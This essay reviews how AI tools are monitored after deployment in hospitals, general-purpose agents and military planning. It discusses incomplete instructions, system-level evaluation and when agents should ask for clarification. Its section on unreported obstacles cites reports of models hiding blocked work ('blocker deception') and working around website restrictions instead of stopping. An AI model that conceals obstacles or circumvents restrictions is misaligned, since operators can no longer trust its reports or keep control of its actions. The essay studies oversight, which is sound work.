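Harvey (2026) writes in *Sharp focus* that during 2026 the UK, EU and US all shifted more of their oversight of medical AI towards monitoring after release. The evidence on what hospitals do is patchy but mostly discouraging. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a systematic review focused on the US, reports that 47.4% of hospitals did not assess the accuracy of their AI and 51.4% had no protocol for assessing bias. A hospital that has never measured a tool's accuracy on its own patients has no local baseline for detecting a decline.

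*AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI. Nearly all the studies had involved doctors during development and testing, but none reported a formal way for clinicians to continue overseeing the tool after deployment. Yesil does not name the review, and a study may fail to report oversight that exists. Even if the 12 were a random sample and their reports were complete, as many as 22% of all deployments could have formal oversight. The finding is a reason for concern, but it does not prove that such oversight is absent everywhere.

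Many tools are also released without strong evidence. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, could link only 34 of 1,357 FDA-authorised AI devices to registered prospective trials. Three had been evaluated on outcomes such as death or readmission. Manufacturers may have run other tests without registering or publishing them, and a trial of patient outcomes may be unnecessary for software that only measures something on a scan. But if nobody has established that a tool helps patients, re-validation can show only that it still predicts as well as before.

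Many rules rely on clinicians to catch what formal testing misses. The FDA, the EU and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review AI output, but BMJ Future Health (2026) calls this a fragile assumption because clinicians already work at the limits of their time and attention. The heart-sound experiment supports this concern, since only six of 48 participants mentioned unprompted that the system had deteriorated.

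Some organisations do use clinicians' disagreement systematically. Dr Luckraj, a former chief medical officer of Healthdirect Australia, told Pulse+IT that a feedback loop for clinicians' overrides was one of the most valuable safeguards in a national virtual care service that used AI for triage. Although this is one manager's account, without published results, it comes closer to checking whether a tool's goals match its operators' than the other examples, which mostly concern accuracy, bias and patient outcomes.

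## What changes when the tool is a general-purpose AI model?

Most of the tools described so far do one job. A sepsis model takes a fixed set of hospital data and returns a risk score, so its developer knows what to test. A general-purpose model, such as the language models behind ChatGPT and Claude, does whatever the operator asks. The same model may summarise a patient's notes and then draft a staffing plan. An agent is a model that also uses software, for example to open files or send emails, and works through several steps on its own.

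A general-purpose AI model has no fixed task to validate, because operators in effect write a new specification each time they type a request. A developer can test thousands of requests, but the results hold only for similar ones.

The model may also change before anyone has finished evaluating it. OpenAI published its system card (a safety report) for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. It followed with *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) on 7 October, *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) for GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October, and *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November. These are different models from one family, and customers don't have to adopt each one, but a team that did would have used each model for an average of 25 days before the next release. The manager in the earlier override example needed about 800 decisions on each side of a change to detect it, which would take eight weeks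 per side at 20 decisions per working day.

### What people leave out of their instructions

Suppose a staff officer asks a model for the fastest way to get a supply convoy to a base by dawn. The commander also wants the main bridge kept clear for ambulances, but nobody writes this down because everyone on the staff knows it. The model recommends a route over the bridge. The commander will reject the plan even if the model's forecast of the arrival time is perfect.

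*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) points out that people often leave out what seems obvious to them, so such omissions are not random. The missing weight on calls to the next sector was a similar gap, but the developer made that omission once, whereas an operator using a general-purpose model can leave something out of every request.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, measured how much this matters. They took 48 computer tasks, such as setting access permissions for a directory, and wrote complete instructions for each. They then wrote versions in which the goal, the context or the constraints were ambiguous or missing. They ran five models in four harnesses, which are the programs that give a model its context and tools, for a total of 20,160 runs. They judged every run against the complete instructions:

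| Instructions | Finished the task | Obeyed the constraints | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

Most runs without the goal failed to complete the work, which a user would notice. When the constraints were missing, the agents finished as many tasks as they did with complete instructions, but they broke a constraint in every task they finished. A user who checked only whether the work was done would not have noticed the difference.

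The researchers deliberately gave the agents tools that would break the constraints, so the 4.7% is not an estimate for everyday use. It is also hard to blame an agent for breaking a rule it was never given. But the operator still gets an unwanted result that looks finished.

### Can tests of the model predict how it behaves in use?

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, argue that they cannot. They write the behaviour of a system in use as

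B = f(M, S, C)

where M is the model, S is the scaffolding (the instructions, memory, tools and screens around it) and C is the deployment context. Suppose two hospitals use the same model to answer questions about drug interactions. One passes each question straight to the model. The other adds instructions that make the model ask about the patient's history, medicines and allergies before it recommends anything. The two systems behave differently, but a test of the model alone gives both hospitals the same score.

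The researchers distinguish four kinds of evidence, which concern a model's training, its answers to fixed prompts, its conversations with users, and a whole system in use. They argue that a claim about one of these needs evidence of the same kind, and that most current evidence concerns answers to fixed prompts.

To support this, they examined 16 benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models. Two trained coders who were not among the authors scored each benchmark on eight aspects of working with a user, as 0 (absent), 1 (partial or incidental) or 2 (explicitly measured). Their agreement was 0.87 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Counting the benchmarks with each score gives:

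| Aspect | Benchmarks that measure it explicitly | Benchmarks that touch on it |
|---|---|---|
| Clarifying unclear requests | 1 | 5 |
| User control over how the model works | 0 | 1 |
| Helping the user check the answer | 0 | 0 |
| Keeping track of earlier messages | 4 | 3 |
| Building shared understanding | 2 | 4 |
| Who has to repair misunderstandings | 1 | 1 |
| Adapting to the individual user | 1 | 1 |
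| Realistic rules, review and authority | 1 | 10 |

Some of these zeros are unsurprising. MMLU-Pro, for example, is essentially an exam, and nobody designed it to measure how a model handles unclear requests. The results also depend on which benchmarks the audit included. Huang and colleagues list others, including ClarifyBench and AppWorld-UL, that do score how agents ask for clarification. The audit is therefore good evidence about well-known benchmarks, but not about all the benchmarks researchers have built.

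Vishwarupe and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which they gave three models 15 medical, legal and technical questions under four sets of instructions. Twelve of the questions left out necessary information. Coders who did not know which instructions a model had received scored the 180 transcripts. One set told the model to state its assumptions and uncertainty and to suggest ways to check the answer. On the 12 incomplete questions, these instructions raised Claude Opus 4.7's average score for helping the user check from 0.42 to 2.00, the maximum. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, scored 0.33 with or without them. Llama 4 Scout scored 1.25 without them and 0.50 with them, though its differences between the sets of instructions were not statistically significant.

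Each average comes from only 12 answers, so the exact figures mean little, but the difference between Claude and GPT-4o is too large to dismiss. The coders scored what the models wrote, so the experiment does not show whether users would have caught more errors.

The much larger AM-Bench study supports the same conclusion. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna did best of the five models with complete instructions, but came fourth and fifth when results were averaged over the incomplete instructions. Changing the harness from OpenClaw to NullClaw raised the average success rate of DeepSeek's V4 Pro by 8.6 percentage points and lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's by 8.1. Someone who chose a model by its score on complete instructions, or a harness by its results with another model, could easily have chosen badly.

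The best counter-argument is that testing whole systems is impractical. If every combination of model, scaffold (the software around the model) and workplace counts as a separate system, five models, four scaffolds and ten workplaces make 200 systems to test. Testing the model alone takes few resources, is repeatable, and lets people compare products from different companies. Vishwarupe and colleagues accept that comparison matters. They propose testing models under a few standard scaffolds and reporting results as "model M under scaffold S in context C" instead of calling a model aligned.

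The counter-argument is a good reason to use model scores to draw up a shortlist, since a model that cannot add up travel times will probably plan convoys badly in most software. But it does not justify approving a system for use. Vishwarupe and colleagues also slightly overstate their case when they say that evidence from a lower level sets an upper limit on what to expect at a higher one. Their own experiment contradicts this, because Claude did far better with the right instructions than without them. An organisation that relies on model scores alone could therefore reject a good system as well as approve a bad one.

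Another objection is that companies already measure their systems in use, through clicks, repeat visits and completed tasks. The researchers reply that these figures measure the company's goals, not whether users can check what they receive. For example, AM-Bench's 77.5% completion rate with missing constraints looks reassuring but conceals the problem.

### Military plans

Even when the outcome of a military plan is known, it may be unclear whether the advice was good. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) reviewed proposed uses of AI to support commanders' decisions and grouped the difficulties under the system's scope, its data, and how people and machines work together.

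CSET distinguishes predictions based on physical laws from predictions about people. A model can estimate how long a convoy needs to drive 80 miles far better than whether the enemy will attack, because combat data are scarce and opponents try to distort them through deception. Language models can also present wrong information confidently and make up justifications for it. CSET concludes that no system can remove the uncertainty about questions such as what the enemy will do, so commanders still have to use their own judgement.

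Pfaff (2026), in *From Reliability to Fit*, argues that reliability is the wrong standard for such questions. Pfaff, who directs a research department at the US Army War College, borrows a distinction from the economists John Kay and Mervyn King. A puzzle has a right answer that more data can help to find, while a mystery has no objectively correct answer. Whether an image shows an enemy vehicle is a puzzle, because someone can in principle check, and developers can retrain a model that got it wrong. Which plan to follow is a mystery, because a plan may fail even though it was the best one available, or succeed even though it rested on a false pattern in the data.

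Statistics would rarely show which tool works better either. Suppose operations succeed 50% of the time with one planning tool and 60% with another. An 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level would require about 390 comparable operations with each tool. No commander will have that many, and a new version of the model would come out long before they were finished.

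Pfaff proposes that commanders judge how well the whole system of people and machines fits the situation, and repeat that judgement in every cycle of planning and action. They would consider three things:

- Representation: does the system detect the relevant information and present it clearly?
- Inference: are its explanations plausible in this context, or do they repeat old patterns?
- Adaptation: do its explanations lead to timely decisions, and does feedback change its picture of the situation?

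This has an advantage for detecting misalignment because Pfaff wants staff to be able to question whether they have the right goals, whereas most of the monitoring methods described earlier take the goal as given. But the article is a commentary without an experiment, and it gives no threshold for when fit becomes too poor. Two officers could disagree about whether a plan's explanations are plausible and have no way to settle the question. Pfaff compares commanders to predators, which need to catch only enough prey to survive. That comparison suits decisions that an army makes often and can recover from, but not a single decision that could start a war.

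Reliability and fit can also apply to different parts of the same plan. Staff can check the convoy's fuel, speed and the load limit of each bridge in the ordinary way, and if the tool gets these wrong, there is no need to discuss fit. They can then spend their time on the assumptions about the enemy and what the commander is willing to risk.

CSET's recommendations work with either standard. CSET recommends that commanders decide when, where and for what purpose their staff may use a system, and prepare staff to change its settings as conditions and risk tolerance change. Under this approach, a new goal is a reason to adjust the tool. CSET also recommends examinations for operators in lethal operations, regular certification of the units that use the tools, and an officer in each unit who records system faults and user mistakes.

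### Obstacles that the operator never hears about

Suppose the model that plans the convoy can't open the file with the bridges' load limits. It uses a typical limit instead and doesn't mention the file. The officer could reasonably have accepted that or sent someone to find the correct figure, but doesn't know there is a choice to make, because the finished plan looks the same as one that used the real limits.

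OpenAI found behaviour of this kind in its own tests. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (OpenAI, November 2026) reports that the new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI calls this "blocker deception" in its system card. Instructions that OpenAI added to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce the omissions. The same model may therefore report obstacles less often in other software, which is consistent with the argument about scaffolding.

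Anthropic reported a related problem in October 2026, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. During tests and internal work, its model Claude took unintended actions on real websites, in most cases by working around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. A restriction often reflects what somebody wants, so an agent that works around it overrules that person without asking.

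Both reports show that greater ability does not remove the problem, but neither establishes how often it happens in ordinary work. Mowshowitz (2026), reviewing GPT-6.2 Astra in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, had a similar impression that the model solves extremely hard problems but has extreme difficulty working out what the user wanted.

Unreported obstacles also undermine override monitoring. If the officer can't tell whether a plan uses real or guessed load limits, they will reject both kinds equally often, so the override rate won't change as guesses become more common.

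### Testing on real work

One remedy is to test models on real requests. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes a simulation on more than 54,000 tasks from its staff's use of Codex. GPT-6 Astra produced about half as many higher-severity flags as GPT-5.6 Sol.

The sample's size is a strength. If a type of failure never appeared in 54,000 tasks, and the monitoring would always have caught it, the 3/n rule puts its rate in similar work below about 1 in 18,000. But OpenAI's staff are not typical users, and coding differs from convoy planning. OpenAI cautions in the GPT-6 Astra system card that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

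Flags also mark behaviour that looks improper, so they can miss results that the user didn't want. For example, a plan that blocks the ambulances' bridge would probably raise no flag. To find such cases, an organisation could randomly sample its own requests each month and ask the people who made them to compare the results with what they had in mind. This is slow, but it works for any kind of task, and the organisation can repeat it whenever the supplier changes the model.

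### Recording how operators hand over work

Accepting or rejecting the final result is only a small part of what an agent's operator does. They may hand over half of a task, check one file and take over again near the end. In *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI*, Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati (2026) propose logs that record what the person handed over, how they checked the work, and whether they noticed a problem and took back control.

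Such a log could show which plans an officer checked before accepting and which the officer accepted unread, which an override rate cannot show. It would not contain the officer's reasons. It would help less with an unreported obstacle, because people rarely check for a problem they have no reason to suspect.

The researchers have not yet built or tested these logs. Their evidence comes from 56 engineering students, who saw an AI system's answers to questions about seven short videos and said how they would use it for a similar task. In 59% of cases they said they would use it but check the output, in 29% they would not use it, and in 12% they would leave the task to it entirely. Even when they reported high trust, they chose to keep some control 79% of the time. The students also became more willing to delegate from one task to the next, but their trust showed no such trend, so a questionnaire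 about trust could miss a gradual decline in checking. However, the students were describing a future task, and people under time pressure may check much less than they say they would.

### Asking when the instructions run out

The most direct remedy is for the agent to ask, but agents in AM-Bench rarely did. How often they asked depended heavily on the harness. When instructions were incomplete, agents asked in 26.6% of runs in NullClaw and in 8.5% to 10.7% of runs in the other three harnesses.

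The agents' questions went unanswered, so Huang and colleagues estimated how often the agents would have succeeded if each one that asked had then done as well as it did with complete instructions. The success rate would have risen from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from 0% to 3.2% when the constraints were missing. An agent can tell that it has no goal, but it has little reason to ask about the bridge if it has never heard about the ambulances.

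Developers can train agents to ask for clarification more often. *CLEAT* (2026) presents a training method that led an agent to ask for clarification on 85.6% of the vague instructions in one test. The agent was right about whether to ask 84% of the time across vague and complete instructions. The second figure matters more, because an agent that always asks would score perfectly on the vague instructions alone.

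Every question also takes some of the operator's time. If a question takes two minutes to answer and a wrong assumption causes 40 minutes of extra work, asking saves time on average when the chance of being wrong is above 5%. But someone who supervises five agents, each asking four such questions an hour, would spend 40 minutes of every hour answering them. At that point, answering one question leaves less time for the others and for the operator's other work.

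Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, study this competition mathematically. In their example, one coding agent needs to know which time zone defines a business day, and another needs to know whether a customer can combine two discounts. Both questions go to the same person. Each agent can also search old records for the answer. Let p be the probability that the records contain it, and α the probability that a single search finds it if it is there. After k failed searches, the probability that the next one succeeds is

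q(k) = pα(1 − α)^k / (1 − p + p(1 − α)^k)

If p is 60% and α is 50%, the first search has a 30% chance of success. That chance falls to 21% after one failure, 14% after two and 8% after three. At some point, asking becomes a better choice than searching again.

An agent with other work to do may be better off asking a person sooner, because it can do that work while it waits. The best order for answering questions depends on all the waiting tasks, so no agent can work out its priority alone. The researchers' method estimates how much each pair of tasks would delay each other by sharing one person. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, it reduced the combined penalty for delays, searches and interruptions by an average of 18% to 31% compared with three standard rules for when to ask. That penalty was on average within 0.07% of the lowest possible.

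The calculation assumes that every answer is correct and that each agent knows what it is missing. It can therefore reduce the burden of asking about known gaps, but it does not help an agent discover an unstated constraint.

OpenAI describes a simpler division of labour for GPT-6 Astra in Codex. The agent makes assumptions about routine gaps, can ask a question while it continues other work, and waits for an answer before consequential decisions. This seems sensible, but the agent has to identify which decisions are consequential, and it may classify using the main bridge as routine when that choice matters a great deal to the commander.

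Agents can also state their assumptions and carry on. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) distinguishes this response to an incomplete request from asking a question and from failing to notice the gap. "This route uses the main bridge" takes a few seconds to read and does not hold up the work. The officer who reads it knows about the ambulances and can point out a constraint that the model missed. The officer probably wouldn't read a list of 50 assumptions, so the agent should start with those that would change the plan most if they were wrong.
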